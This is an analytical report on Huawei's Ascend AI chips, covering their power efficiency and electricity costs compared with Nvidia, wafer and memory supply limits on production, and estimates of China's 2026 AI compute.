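The cabinet's BF16 peak is 31.1 PFLOP/s, or 486 TFLOP/s per chip, which matches the middle of the three speed grades that Lockwood lists for the 950DT. The cabinet does over 40% less arithmetic per watt than CloudMatrix in BF16 and 8-bit formats, and beats it only in FP4 and memory bandwidth.

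Nvidia's next system, Vera Rubin, widens the gap. Nvidia allocates 227 kW to each rack, or about 11 TFLOP/s per watt in FP4, nearly ten times the Atlas 950's figure. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia also claims 5.4 times Blackwell's performance per megawatt. Peak FP4 performance per watt is only about 2.2 times the GB200's, so most of the claimed gain must come from something other than peak arithmetic speed.

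### Where the power goes

The only available power rating for a single 910C is 700 W, from EvoKernel's *昇腾 910C*, an entry in an unofficial database. The figure may be unreliable, because the same entry lists four memory stacks when the chip has eight. At 700 W each, 384 chips would draw 269 kW, or 48% of the system's total.

The optical modules use much less power. Architects' Tech Alliance's *Can Huawei’s CloudMatrix 384 Outpace Nvidia’s GB200?*, a secondhand summary of the SemiAnalysis work, gives a figure of about 6.5 W per port. The system's 6,912 modules would draw 45 kW, or 8% of the total. That leaves 245 kW for the 192 CPUs, their memory, the switches, the fans and losses in the power supplies.

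Most of the efficiency gap between CloudMatrix and Nvidia's system comes from the chips. A 910C at 700 W needs about 0.90 W per TFLOP/s in BF16, while a B200 at 1,000 W needs 0.44. Removing all 45 kW used by the optics, which people often blame for the gap, would only lower Nvidia's performance-per-watt advantage from 2.3x to 2.1x.

Huawei compares much better with the older H100. SemiAnalysis estimates that a cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 150 MW for its computing equipment, or 1,500 W per GPU. The GPU itself uses 700 W of that, and its share of the rest of the server uses about 575 W. A 910C with its share of CloudMatrix draws almost the same power and has about three-quarters of the H100's peak arithmetic throughput, so it is only about 20% less efficient.

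### From the chip to the whole site

Power figures describe a chip, a system or a site, and mixing them up can produce a threefold error. The site figure includes cooling and electrical losses, which engineers express as power usage effectiveness (PUE):

**site power = power of the computing equipment × PUE**

*How China is managing the rising energy demand from data centres* (Ye, 2025) reports that China's data centres averaged a PUE of 1.48 at the end of a three-year efficiency plan, and that the government wanted large ones to reach 1.25 by 2025. At those values, one CloudMatrix draws 699 to 827 kW from the grid. Power per chip rises from 700 W for the 910C alone to 1,456 W with the rest of the system included, and to about 1,800 to 2,150 W with the site's overhead included.

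Epoch AI estimates total power by multiplying a chip's power rating by 2.5 to cover everything else. For 384 chips at 700 W, this gives 672 kW, close to the lower site figure.

These figures are full-load ratings or estimates, not measurements. According to Nvidia's documentation, a rack can draw less power than its allocation, depending on the workload. For example, decode may leave many arithmetic units idle, and idle units use less power. Ratings are right for sizing a grid connection but will usually overstate the energy bill.

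A real site gives a rough check. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, an entry in its directory of AI data centres, covers a Huawei campus in Inner Mongolia with 910B and 910C chips. It estimates 170 MW of computing equipment and 1.6 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second, or 0.94 TOPS per watt, compared with 1.07 on paper for CloudMatrix. The agreement is encouraging, but the estimate is not independent because it draws on chip efficiency as well as satellite images of the cooling equipment.

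### Energy per token and per training operation

A watt is one joule per second, so the conversion to useful work is short:

**energy per token = watts per chip ÷ tokens per second per chip**

The table applies this to the measured inference speeds, using system power. The B200 row borrows the GB200's 2,014 W.

| Work | Ascend (joules per token) | Nvidia (joules per token) | Ascend ÷ Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|
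| R1 decode, 910C and GB200 in FP8 | 0.62 | 0.22 | 2.8 |
| R1 decode, 910C and GB200 in FP4 | 0.62 | 0.15 | 4.1 |
| R1 prefill, 910C and GB200 in FP8 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 2.4 |
| R1 prefill, 910C and GB200 in FP4 | 0.26 | 0.08 | 3.3 |
| R1 decode, 910C and H100 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 1.1 |
| V4.1 Flash decode, 950DT and B200 | 0.19 | 0.08 | 2.4 |

The first and fifth rows give different figures for the 910C because the prompts were longer in the H100 comparison. Response time has a bigger effect than prompt length. When users want a token every 15 ms, the 910C's speed falls to 538 tokens/s and each token takes up to 2.7 joules.

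For training, the energy per operation is the power draw divided by the useful arithmetic per second. On a 910C, the tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro run uses about 6 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, and the public recipe uses about 17. A GB300 would use about 2.6 if it reached the speed projected for it earlier and drew as much power as a GB200. So a well-tuned Ascend run uses a little over twice as much energy per operation as the GB300 would, and a poorly tuned one uses six to seven times as much.

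A training run the size of LongCat-2.0's, at 10²⁵ operations, would use 16 GWh on 910Cs with the tuned software and 47 GWh with the public recipe. At 5.6 cents per kWh, the difference is about $1.7 million, excluding cooling.

### Does a 950DT match a GB300 on energy?

Cunningham reaches a more favourable result for Huawei. Assuming each user gets answers at an acceptable speed, Cunningham estimates that a 950DT uses about as much energy per token as a GB300, and that a 910C uses about three times as much as a 950DT. Cunningham doesn't state the power assumed for each chip, and the similar result for the 950DT and GB300 is hard to reproduce from published ratings.

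In the model, a GB300 has 2.9 to 3.3 times the throughput of a 950DT. To use the same energy per token, the GB300 would have to draw proportionally more power, or 4.5 to 5.2 kW per GPU if Huawei's figure of 100 kW per cabinet is right. A GB200 draws about 2 kW including its share of the rack, and even a Rubin GPU gets only 3.2 kW.

The equality would hold if a 950DT drew about 610 to 690 W with everything included. That is close to what one card uses without its server. Lockwood lists under 600 W for the Atlas 350, which carries a slower 950PR. A draw of about 610 W would also explain the 910C result, because a 950DT has 25% more memory bandwidth than a 910C and would then use a third of the energy per token. Perhaps the model includes only the chip's own power for the 950DT but a whole system's power for the others, or assumes a draw far below the 950DT's rating.

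Based on the published ratings, a 950DT uses roughly 2 to 2.5 times as much energy per token as a GB300. If memory bandwidth is the limit, a 910C uses about 1.2 times as much energy per token as a 950DT when both chips store the model in eight bits, and at most 2.3 times as much when the 950DT uses FP4. Power measurements from a working 950DT cluster could still prove these figures wrong.

### A year of electricity for 16,000 chips

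Cunningham calculates that DeepSeek's reported 16,000 Huawei chips, assuming they are all 910Cs, could form about 42 CloudMatrix systems and draw about 23 MW. If they were 950DTs, they would fill 250 cabinets and draw 25 MW.

The bill follows in three steps:

1. **Equipment:** 16,000 × 1,456 W = 23.3 MW.
2. **Site:** 23.3 MW × 1.25 = 29.1 MW.
3. **Energy:** 29.1 MW × 8,760 hours = 255 GWh a year.

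Tom's Hardware gives an electricity price of $56 per MWh, or 5.6 cents per kWh, in some Chinese regions in 2025. At that price, the year's electricity costs $14.3 million. According to Lockwood, a CloudMatrix 384 sells for $8.2 million, so 42 systems cost $344 million.

Electricity prices vary widely within China. Baidu's chief financial officer, Henry He, says they are as low as 5 cents in western provinces such as Ningxia and Gansu, and 25 cents in Beijing or Shanghai (quoted in Gordon, 2026, *China could be the 'big winner' in the AI race*).

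| Price per kWh | Electricity for a year | Share of the systems' purchase price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cents | $12.8 million | 3.7% |
| 5.6 cents | $14.3 million | 4.2% |
| 25 cents | $63.8 million | 18.5% |

With an average PUE of 1.48 instead of 1.25, each bill rises by 18%.

Huawei's lower efficiency accounts for only part of the power bill. NVL72s with the same total BF16 peak would draw about 10 MW before cooling, so the lower efficiency adds about 13 MW, or $8 million a year at 5.6 cents per kWh. That is 2.4% of the purchase price, which will hardly deter a company that can't buy Nvidia's systems.

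Henry He also told an audience that power can make up about 35% of inference costs. That is too high for this example in a region with cheap electricity. Spreading the purchase price over four years gives $86 million a year, and electricity is then 14% of the combined cost. At 25 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity is 43%, so the 35% figure fits either a location where power is more expensive or equipment that the owner has already paid off.

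The power bill is even smaller relative to revenue. By DeepSeek's figures, a 950DT earns 117.9 yuan an hour at 80% load. Its electricity, including cooling, would cost about 0.7 yuan an hour at 5.6 cents per kWh and a little over 3 yuan at 25 cents.

### Does power limit Ascend deployment in China?

Patel and colleagues argued in 2025 that China has "No Power Constraints, just Silicon Constraints". They pointed out that since 2011 China had added as much generating capacity as the entire US grid has. Goldman Sachs expects China to have about 400 GW to spare by 2030, which Gordon reports is three times what the world's data centres will need.

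China used 10,368 TWh of electricity in 2025, according to S&P Global's *China's 2025 power consumption tops 10 trillion kWh for first time* (2026). A million 910Cs running all year at a PUE of 1.25 would need 16 TWh, or 0.15% of that.

Internet data services used 89.2 TWh in the first ten months of 2026, or 1% of national demand, according to the National Energy Administration's *2026年1-10月份全社会用电量同比增长3.7%* (2026). Their use rose 40.8% in a year, which accounts for about 8% of the growth in total demand. Electric-vehicle charging contributed twice as much to that growth. Total demand grew by 3.7%, well below the 5% to 6% that the China Electricity Council had forecast for the year, according to Xinhua's *Power use surges in China's EV charging, data service sectors in October* (2026).

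That category probably leaves out many data centres. Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026) gives 170 TWh for the country's computing centres. China Daily's *Data center electricity consumption to nearly quadruple by 2030* (2026) forecasts 774 TWh. To reach that by 2030, data centre consumption would have to grow by about 115 TWh a year from 2025, nearly a quarter of the growth in China's total consumption in 2025. China could probably generate that much, but its planners could no longer treat data centres as negligible.

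National totals are also a poor guide to any one site. China's renewable resources are mostly in the north, while demand is concentrated near the southeastern coast, and Ye reports that sending power between the two regions is expensive. Training and offline work can move inland to cheap electricity, but services that need quick replies tend to stay in the east. AsiaOne's *China's push for green power use in AI projects faces hurdles* (2026) reports that grid operators are wary of the added risk from AI data centres, whose peak demand is hard to forecast. The experts in Yicai Global's article suggest moving non-urgent jobs to hours with plenty of renewable power, which suits training better than chat.

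Existing buildings also limit how many cabinets can be installed. Huawei's Atlas 900 PoD, an earlier cabinet with 64 Ascend chips, draws at most 43 kW, less than half as much as the new cabinet with the same number of chips. A hall with power and cooling for the old cabinets could therefore fill fewer than half its places with new ones. CloudMatrix is easier to house because its 16 racks average 35 kW each, compared with 145 kW for an NVL72. Its large floor area can thus help in an old building, although it is a disadvantage in a new one.

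New sites take time to reach full operation. At Horinger, Building 4 was structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, but Epoch AI dates its full operation to May 2026. Epoch AI assumes about two years from the start of a building's shell to full operation. It also cites a rack occupancy of about 76% for the surrounding district, so some finished rack spaces are empty.

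Electricity costs matter enough that Chinese local governments have subsidised them. Semafor's *China slashes big data centers’ electric bills* (2025) relays a Financial Times report that they cut bills by up to half for some of the largest data centres using domestic chips. Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent had faced higher electricity costs after Beijing banned certain Nvidia chips. Wccftech names Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia among the places offering the discount, which doesn't apply to foreign chips. Halving the price would offset most of a 2.3-fold disadvantage in energy use, at the local government's expense.

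Power therefore affects where Ascend systems are installed, how soon they start and who pays to run them, but it doesn't explain why China has so few. A tenth of Goldman's projected spare capacity could run about 22 million 910Cs and their cooling. According to Epoch AI, the supply of high-bandwidth memory currently limits Huawei's production.

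## Count the chips made

Huawei doesn't publish how many Ascend chips it makes. Analysts estimate the number by following silicon from the wafer to the finished package:

**chips = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield ÷ dies per package × packaging yield**

A wafer is a disc of silicon 300 mm across on which a foundry prints many dies at once. Yield is the share that works. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corp. (SMIC), China's leading foundry, now prints most of Huawei's dies. Each package also needs memory, which sets a second limit:

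**most chips possible = memory stacks × packaging yield ÷ stacks per chip**

Production can't exceed the smaller of the two results. The table works out the first formula for one wafer.

| Factor | 910C | 950PR or 950DT | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dies per wafer | 80 | 143 | Die area and wafer size |
| Die yield | 18% | 35% | Yield formula below |
| Dies per package | 2 | 2 | Chip design |
| Packaging yield | 80% | 80% | Epoch AI's assumption for the 910 series |
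| Finished chips per wafer | 5.7 | 20 | Product of the above |

A 300 mm wafer has room for 106 dies of 665 mm² by area alone, or about 80 after the usual correction for its round edge. A failed package normally wastes its memory as well as its compute dies, so packaging yield affects how much Huawei needs of both. A 910C holds eight memory stacks, so at an 80% packaging yield Huawei uses ten for each chip it can sell.

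### How die size affects yield

Defects fall on a wafer more or less at random, so a larger die is more likely to catch one. The simplest formula assumes that any defect ruins the die:

**die yield = e^(−defect density × die area)**

Epoch AI assumes that 70% of Huawei's Kirin 9020 phone chips work. Each chip measures 137 mm², which implies 0.26 defects per square centimetre. The table applies the same defect density to larger dies.

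| Die | Area (mm²) | Average defects per die | Yield | Good dies per wafer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 9020 | 137 | 0.36 | 70% | 321 |
| Ascend 950 | 400 | 1.04 | 35% | 51 |
| Ascend 910C | 665 | 1.73 | 18% | 14 |
| Largest printable size, roughly | 800 | 2.08 | 12% | 8 |

A wafer therefore produces about 3.5 times as many 950s as 910Cs. Each 950 has a third less 8-bit arithmetic throughput than a 910C, but a wafer of 950s provides 2.4 times as much in total as a wafer of 910Cs.

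The 70% starting point is an assumption, and reported yields vary. In February 2025, the Financial Times reported that Huawei's AI chip yield had reached nearly 40%, up from about 20% a year earlier. For a 665 mm² die, a 20% yield implies 0.24 defects per square centimetre, close to the figure from the phone chip, and a 40% yield implies 0.14. At the lower density, 58% of the 950's dies would work instead of 35%.

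Later reports are less precise. Bloomberg's *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, from September 2025, quoted people familiar with the matter who called yields "underwhelming" but said output had improved over the summer. SMIC makes the 950PR on a newer process called N+3, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. The defect density of N+3 may differ from that of the older process, which adds uncertainty for the 950.

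US-led restrictions keep Huawei's manufacturing partners from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, as Fortune's *China's chip advances stall as U.S. curbs hit Huawei AI product* (2024) explained. So for both processes, SMIC has to print its finest patterns in several passes with older machines, which slows production and creates more opportunities for mistakes.

### Selling partly faulty dies

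The formula underestimates the share of usable AI chips, because a defect often damages only one of a die's many cores. Huawei can switch that core off and sell the chip as a slower version. This probably explains some of the variation among 910Bs, which have 20 to 25 matrix units per die, and some of the many versions of the 950.

Suppose cores that Huawei can switch off take up 60% of a 910C die, a figure chosen for illustration. At the phone chip's defect density, 18% of dies have no defects and 31% have exactly one. In 60% of the dies with one defect, the defect falls on a core that can be switched off, which makes another 18% of all dies usable. Dies with two defects, both on such cores, add roughly 10%, for a total yield of about 46%.

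The same factory can have a yield of 18% or 46% depending on whether "working" means perfect or saleable. A reported 40% may include rescued dies, in which case the defect density is higher than 0.14 and the 950's yield of perfect dies is below 58%. A production estimate should count saleable dies but use a lower average peak performance, because giving rescued dies the specifications of a perfect chip would overstate the compute.

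### Does SMIC have enough wafers?

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, a SemiAnalysis study (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025), estimates SMIC's capacity for 7 nm and better at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. Tom's Hardware reports a goal of increasing 7 nm and 5 nm output fivefold in two years to 100,000 wafers a month, which implies a starting point of 20,000. That is less than half the SemiAnalysis estimate for the end of 2025, perhaps because the two sources count different processes as advanced.

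Even the lower figure is probably enough. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascend chips, made up of 750,000 950PRs, 430,000 910Cs and 320,000 950DTs. At the yields in the first table, the wafers needed are:

- **950PR and 950DT:** 1,070,000 ÷ 20 = about 53,000.
- **910C:** 430,000 ÷ 5.7 = about 75,000.
- **Total:** 128,000 a year, or 10,700 a month.

That is about a quarter of SMIC's capacity at the end of 2025 by SemiAnalysis's estimate, or a little over half of 20,000. The higher yields implied by the Financial Times report would roughly halve the number of wafers needed.

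Patel and colleagues write that 20,000 wafers a month could produce millions of Ascend dies a month, but they must have meant millions a year. That many wafers have room for only 1.6 million dies of 665 mm², even if every die works. At an 18% yield, they would produce about 285,000 working dies a month, or 3.4 million a year.

SMIC doesn't use all its advanced wafers for Ascend chips. One wafer produces about 320 phone chips but fewer than six 910Cs, and Patel and colleagues say phone processors have so far been the better business. They also report that Huawei has bought more than $9 billion of equipment for its own factories, whose combined output could one day exceed SMIC's. Both facts affect how many dies Huawei could make in an emergency, but neither limits die production much at present.

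### Dies that came from TSMC

Much of Huawei's recent output relied on TSMC, the Taiwanese foundry that makes Nvidia's chips, rather than SMIC. Huawei obtained about $500 million of 7 nm wafers from TSMC in 2024 through an intermediary called Sophgo, according to Epoch AI. This circumvented US export controls. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei in this way obtained more than 2.9 million dies, which can be used in both the 910B and the 910C.

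They also estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascend chips in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. A 910C has two dies and a 910B has one. If the rest of the 2025 chips were 910Bs, the 910Cs used 1,306,000 dies and the 910Bs used 152,000, or 1.46 million in all. The 2024 chips used between 507,000 and about 760,000 dies, depending on how many chips had two. With a 20% packaging loss, the chips from both years required 2.5 to 2.8 million dies.

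The TSMC dies alone could therefore have supplied every Ascend chip of 2024 and 2025. Huawei also used SMIC dies, so it didn't need to use up the TSMC stock, and in September 2025 Patel and colleagues expected that stock to last up to nine more months. So the total of 1.3 million chips in two years isn't evidence that China's own factories could make that many.

Epoch AI reports that a teardown of the 910C found memory from the South Korean companies Samsung and SK Hynix alongside TSMC logic dies. The teardown doesn't show what share of all 910Cs contain these parts. An estimate of the compute China has should include chips made with imported dies and memory, because they work just as well. A forecast has to exclude imported parts for the period after the stocks run down.

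### The memory stockpile

In December 2024, the US announced controls on exports of advanced high-bandwidth memory to China, with full compliance required by the end of the month. According to Patel and colleagues, Samsung sent China 7 million stacks between the announcement and the deadline. They count 13 million stacks from all suppliers, which they calculate could equip 1.6 million 910Cs at eight stacks each. A 20% packaging loss would reduce that to 1.3 million.

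Epoch AI works out what remained at the start of 2026 by assuming that Huawei received 80% of the stacks and subtracting what it had already used:

1. **Huawei's share:** 13 million × 0.8 = 10.4 million stacks.
2. **Used in 910Bs:** 300,000 chips × 4 stacks ÷ 0.8 = 1.5 million.
3. **Used in 910Cs:** 610,000 chips × 8 stacks ÷ 0.8 = 6.1 million.
4. **Left over:** 2.8 million stacks, or enough for 280,000 910Cs.

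Smuggled memory accounts for another 150,000 chips. Epoch AI assumes that some 910Cs made in 2025 used smuggled stacks, which left an equal amount of stockpiled memory for 2026. This brings its estimate to 430,000 910Cs.

Subtracting one large number from another makes the remainder very sensitive to small errors. If Huawei received 70% of the stacks instead of 80%, the stockpile is enough for only 150,000 more 910Cs. At 90%, it is enough for 410,000.

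The starting date matters just as much. Epoch AI subtracts only chips from late 2024 and 2025. If every 910B made in 2024 also used memory from the same 13 million stacks, SemiAnalysis's shipment figures would leave enough for only about 60,000 910Cs. That would fit with what Patel and colleagues expected, which was that foreign memory would run out by about the end of 2025. September price reports show that Huawei was still selling 910Cs in 2026, but it could have made those chips earlier.

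### Memory from Chinese factories

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest maker of DRAM, the type of memory used in phones, computers and HBM. A second SemiAnalysis study, *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents* (Wang, Xie and Patel, 2026), estimates that CXMT used about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM at the end of 2025. The study's forecast for HBM is 30,000 of 350,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. CXMT's total capacity is therefore a poor guide to how many AI chips it can support.

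Wang and colleagues model a 35% yield for memory dies and a 70% yield for stacking them eight high, so only about 25% of the dies on those HBM wafers end up in usable stacks. Factories can test dies before stacking, so the low die yield applies only once. Taller stacks have more capacity but are harder to make, because every added layer is another chance to crack a die or spoil a bond. If a 70% stacking yield comes from eight equally risky steps, each step succeeds about 95.6% of the time, and twelve steps would all succeed only about 58% of the time.

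CXMT also earns more from ordinary memory, which yields over three times as many bits per wafer as HBM. Its share prospectus describes upgrades to its DRAM lines but no HBM project. However, Wang and colleagues expect government pressure to move more wafers to HBM.

The rate of 30,000 wafers a month applies only at the end of 2026, so multiplying it by 12 to get 360,000 would overstate the wafers available for that year's Ascend chips. Epoch AI also assumes that a chip is finished five months after its wafer is started, so chips finished in 2026 come from wafers started between August 2025 and July 2026. If the rate rises steadily, that is at most about 110,000 wafers. Epoch AI says that accounting for both the rising rate and the five-month delay cuts its estimate to a quarter.

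It then assigns Huawei 75% of CXMT's HBM and all the output of XMC, a smaller Chinese company that it models as making a tenth as much. That would be enough for about 240,000 950DTs in 2026. In 2025, Patel and colleagues had expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. The two chip totals are similar, but a 950DT needs only four stacks, fewer than a 910C.

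Epoch AI's estimate of 240,000 chips is also based on the smaller version of the 950DT, which has 96 GB of memory instead of 144 GB. Both versions have four memory stacks and the same bandwidth, so the larger one probably has twelve dies per stack instead of eight. If Huawei shipped only the 144 GB version, the same number of memory dies would be enough for at most 160,000 chips.

Reports from the second half of 2026 raise doubts about even these numbers. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese semiconductor industry gears up for domestic HBM3 production* had said CXMT was on track to make HBM3, the generation its customers want, by the end of 2026. But Wccftech's *China’s Premiere Memory Maker Hits HBM3 Roadblock* reported that the company had missed a target for the first half of the year and hadn't placed orders for mass production. *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing,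 25 November 2026) reported that no Chinese company yet made HBM in volume, although Huawei was shipping its own from a source it didn't name.

Huawei calls the 950DT's memory HiZQ 2.0 and says it designed it in-house, but that doesn't establish who makes the DRAM dies. CXMT could be making a custom product for Huawei, as Wang and colleagues expect, or some of the dies could be foreign. Huawei must have some suitable memory, since working 950DTs exist, but there may still be few of these chips.

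### Smuggled memory

Chinese chipmakers have relied more on grey-market HBM since the 2024 controls, according to three people cited in Reuters' *China’s AI chipmakers raise prices as high-bandwidth memory shortage bites* (2026). Epoch AI estimates the volume by dividing unusually high revenue at two distributors by an assumed price of $15 per gigabyte. It assigns 80% of the memory to Huawei and estimates that this is enough for 80,000 950DTs in 2026, but calls the method highly speculative.

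The price assumption probably makes this estimate too high. Reuters' sources say smuggled HBM typically costs several times what buyers outside China pay. If the true price was $45 per gigabyte, the same revenue would have bought enough HBM for only about 27,000 chips. But some memory may also have reached China through companies this method doesn't cover.

### The 950PR's slower memory

Huawei can avoid the HBM shortage by using other types of memory. Epoch AI thinks the 950PR uses memory similar to LPDDR, the low-power type found in phones, which CXMT makes in large quantities. An apparent photograph of the chip supports this, because the memory modules are too far from the compute dies to be HBM. The 950PR can use slower memory because it is meant for prefill.

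Other accounts of the 950PR's memory differ. Huawei calls it HiBL 1.0 and presents it as a type of HBM. In March, *Huawei ascends in chip stakes with giant orders* (2026), a Reuters story carried by Hong Kong's public broadcaster RTHK, described two versions of the chip, one with ordinary DDR memory for about 50,000 yuan and one with HBM for about 70,000.

The difference matters because the 950PR makes up half of Epoch AI's total. If many buyers choose an HBM version, those chips will need the same scarce memory as the 950DT, so Huawei can't simply add the two production plans together.

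### Comparing the published estimates

The best-known estimates count different things, so they seem to disagree by a factor of five or more. The table converts them to packages and compute dies where possible.

| Source | Packages, 2025 | Dies, 2025 | Packages, 2026 | Dies, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US official, June 2025 | up to 200,000 | up to 400,000 | – | – |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025 | 805,000 | 1.46 million | about 300,000 with only Chinese HBM | – |
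| Bloomberg, September 2025 | up to 700,000 | up to 1 million | 700,000 | up to 1.6 million |
| Wall Street Journal, 2026 | – | – | 1.5 million | – |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 800,000 | – | 1.5 million | 3 million |

The US government's figure is the outlier. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce Department official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 Ascend chips that year, but he didn't show how he reached that number. Patel and colleagues call a reported figure of 200,000 "significantly off the mark". They argue that SMIC would soon need only a small share of its capacity to make more than a million Ascend dies.

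Bloomberg's figures for 2025 are lower than SemiAnalysis's, though they look higher because they count dies rather than packages. Its sources spoke of up to a million dies, including those in about 300,000 910Cs. Each 910C has two dies, so these use 600,000 and leave at most 400,000 for single-die 910Bs, which makes up to 700,000 packages in total. That is close to SemiAnalysis's 805,000, but with fewer than half as many 910Cs. The total number of chips is therefore better established than the mix, which matters a lot because a 910C has twice the performance of a 910B.

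Bloomberg's figure of 1.6 million dies for 2026 amounts to only 700,000 packages, so it doesn't confirm the 1.5 million units in later reports. Bloomberg's sources described 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. The new chip seems to be the 950DT, which has only two compute dies according to Epoch AI. The other two may be the smaller dies that handle input and output.

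Most of the gap between 700,000 and 1.5 million packages comes from the 950PR, which isn't one of the two chips Bloomberg's sources described. RTHK reported that Huawei planned to ship 750,000 of them, which would bring the lower figure to 1.45 million. The mix of chips would still differ from Epoch AI's, which has fewer 910Cs and more 950DTs.

Bloomberg's totals also include dies that Huawei already had in inventory. A TSMC die from 2024 could appear in both years' totals if Huawei hadn't packaged it by the end of 2025, so the two shouldn't be added together.

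### How firm is the 1.5 million?

Epoch AI notes that its median agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units in 2026. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of Epoch AI's total also comes from a Huawei plan.

| Part of the 2026 estimate | Chips | Source of the number | Cautious alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Shipment plan reported in March | 600,000, if Huawei falls a fifth short |
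| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpile and memory smuggled in 2025 | 210,000, if the 910Bs of 2024 used the same stockpile |
| 950DT, Chinese HBM | 240,000 | Model of CXMT and XMC | Almost none, if they have no HBM in volume |
| 950DT, smuggled HBM | 80,000 | Distributors' revenue | 80,000 |
| Total | 1.5 million | | 890,000 |

The four cautious values are unlikely to all be correct. DeepSeek's planned 160,000 950DTs alone would be twice the number in the last column, although The Straits Times doesn't report when they will arrive.

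Revenue gives a rough independent check on the chip count. Huawei expects $12 billion from AI chips in 2026, according to Tom's Hardware. For 1.5 million chips, that is $8,000 each, or about 54,000 yuan at the exchange rate in Reuters' report. Reuters reported that the price of the 950PR rose from roughly 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000 in September. The price of the 910C rose from about 90,000 yuan to over 110,000, and that of the 950DT reached 250,000, or about $37,000.

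Even at start-of-year prices, the 950PRs and 910Cs in Epoch AI's estimate would alone bring in $12.5 billion, leaving nothing for the 950DT. The cautious mix fits better, since it would bring in about $12.4 billion with the 950DT priced at 250,000 yuan and the other chips at the midpoints of their price ranges.

This isn't conclusive, because Huawei keeps some chips for its own cloud business, may give large customers discounts, and may not book revenue from the year's last deliveries until 2027. The forecast could also predate the price rises. But the doubts about memory are all reasons to lower the estimate, so 1.5 million is better treated as the upper part of a range that starts at about 900,000.

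Higher prices are a sign of scarcity, especially for a two-year-old design like the 910C, which would normally get cheaper. The Straits Times reports that Huawei raised the 950DT's price by 60%, citing tight component supply. The 950DT now costs $37,000, nearly double the $20,000 that Epoch AI assumed. A $40,000 B300 therefore provides about six times as much FP4 arithmetic per dollar as the 950DT, compared with 3.4 times under Epoch AI's assumption.

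### Made, shipped and running

A chip packaged in December adds nothing to China's computing power that year, because it still has to be installed in a server, shipped to a data centre and tested. This delay matters for the 2026 chips, which were due late in the year. In March, RTHK expected mass production of the 950PR to begin in April and full shipments only in the second half. The 950DT was due in the fourth quarter.

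Suppose Huawei makes 750,000 950PRs from April to December and 430,000 910Cs over the whole year, both at an even rate, and each chip takes three months to enter service. At the end of December, about 500,000 of the 950PRs and 320,000 of the 910Cs would be running, along with a few of the 950DTs. That is only a little over half of the 1.5 million chips made in 2026.

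## Combine the estimates into a figure for China's AI compute

Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million Ascend chips for 2026 may be too high, but most published totals are based on it. Converting it into H100-equivalents gives a first figure for Huawei's output, which then needs correcting for utilization and downtime. China's total AI compute also includes other companies' chips, imported Nvidia chips and computers that Chinese companies rent abroad.

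### Huawei's output in 2026

The table multiplies Epoch AI's count of each chip by its arithmetic throughput and its memory bandwidth, both relative to an H100.

| Chip | Made in 2026 | H100s each, arithmetic | Total, arithmetic | H100s each, bandwidth | Total, bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | 0.505 | 379,000 | 0.478 | 358,000 |
| 910C | 430,000 | 0.760 | 327,000 | 0.955 | 411,000 |
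| 950DT | 320,000 | 0.505 | 162,000 | 1.194 | 382,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 868,000 | | 1,151,000 |

Epoch AI gets 880,000 for arithmetic. A 910C peak of 780 TFLOP/s instead of 752 accounts for the whole difference.

For Nvidia, Epoch AI estimates 5.9 million chips, equivalent to 23 million H100s, which puts Huawei's output at 3.8% of Nvidia's. Even at the ends of Epoch AI's confidence intervals most favorable to Huawei, that figure rises to only 6%.

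The Nvidia figure depends heavily on Rubin. The average Nvidia chip in the estimate equals 3.9 H100s, while a B300 equals only 2.27. If Rubin's FP8 peak is half its FP4 peak, a Rubin equals about 8.8 H100s, and a quarter of the 5.9 million chips must be Rubins. They supply more than half of Nvidia's total. If Rubin were delayed entirely until 2027 and Nvidia made the same number of chips as B300s, its total would be 13.4 million H100 equivalents and its lead would fall to a factor of 15.

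Huawei's compute is also growing more slowly than its chip count, because the 950 does less arithmetic than the 910C. The number of chips nearly doubles from 800,000 in 2025, but compute rises by only about 60%, from about 550,000 H100-equivalents. That 2025 compute figure is based on SemiAnalysis's mix of chips for the year, which is mostly 910Cs.

Huawei compares better with Nvidia on memory bandwidth. Nvidia's mix, a quarter of which is Rubins, has the bandwidth of about 20 million H100s, 18 times Huawei's 1.15 million. Epoch AI's figure for Huawei is only 0.3 million, or 1.4% of Nvidia's, but it covers just the 240,000 950DTs with Chinese HBM and leaves out the 910Cs and 950PRs, which supply two-thirds of the bandwidth in the table.

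### Allow for utilization and uptime

These totals assume that both companies' chips get the same share of their peak and run for the same share of the time. Two factors correct for that:

**delivered output = paper output × relative utilization × relative uptime**

Relative utilization is the share of peak performance that Ascend chips reach, divided by the share that Nvidia's chips reach on the same work. It equals Nvidia's lead in peak performance divided by its lead in practice. A B200 has the peak performance of 4.5 950DTs, but in DeepSeek's decode runs it matched about 3.2. Relative utilization was therefore 1.4, meaning the Ascend chip reached a larger share of its peak. In training, relative utilization was about 1.0 for the tuned DeepSeek-V4-Pro run, about 0.5 for the 505-billion-parameter run and about 0.3 for the public recipe. All three training figures rely on a projected speed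 for the GB300.

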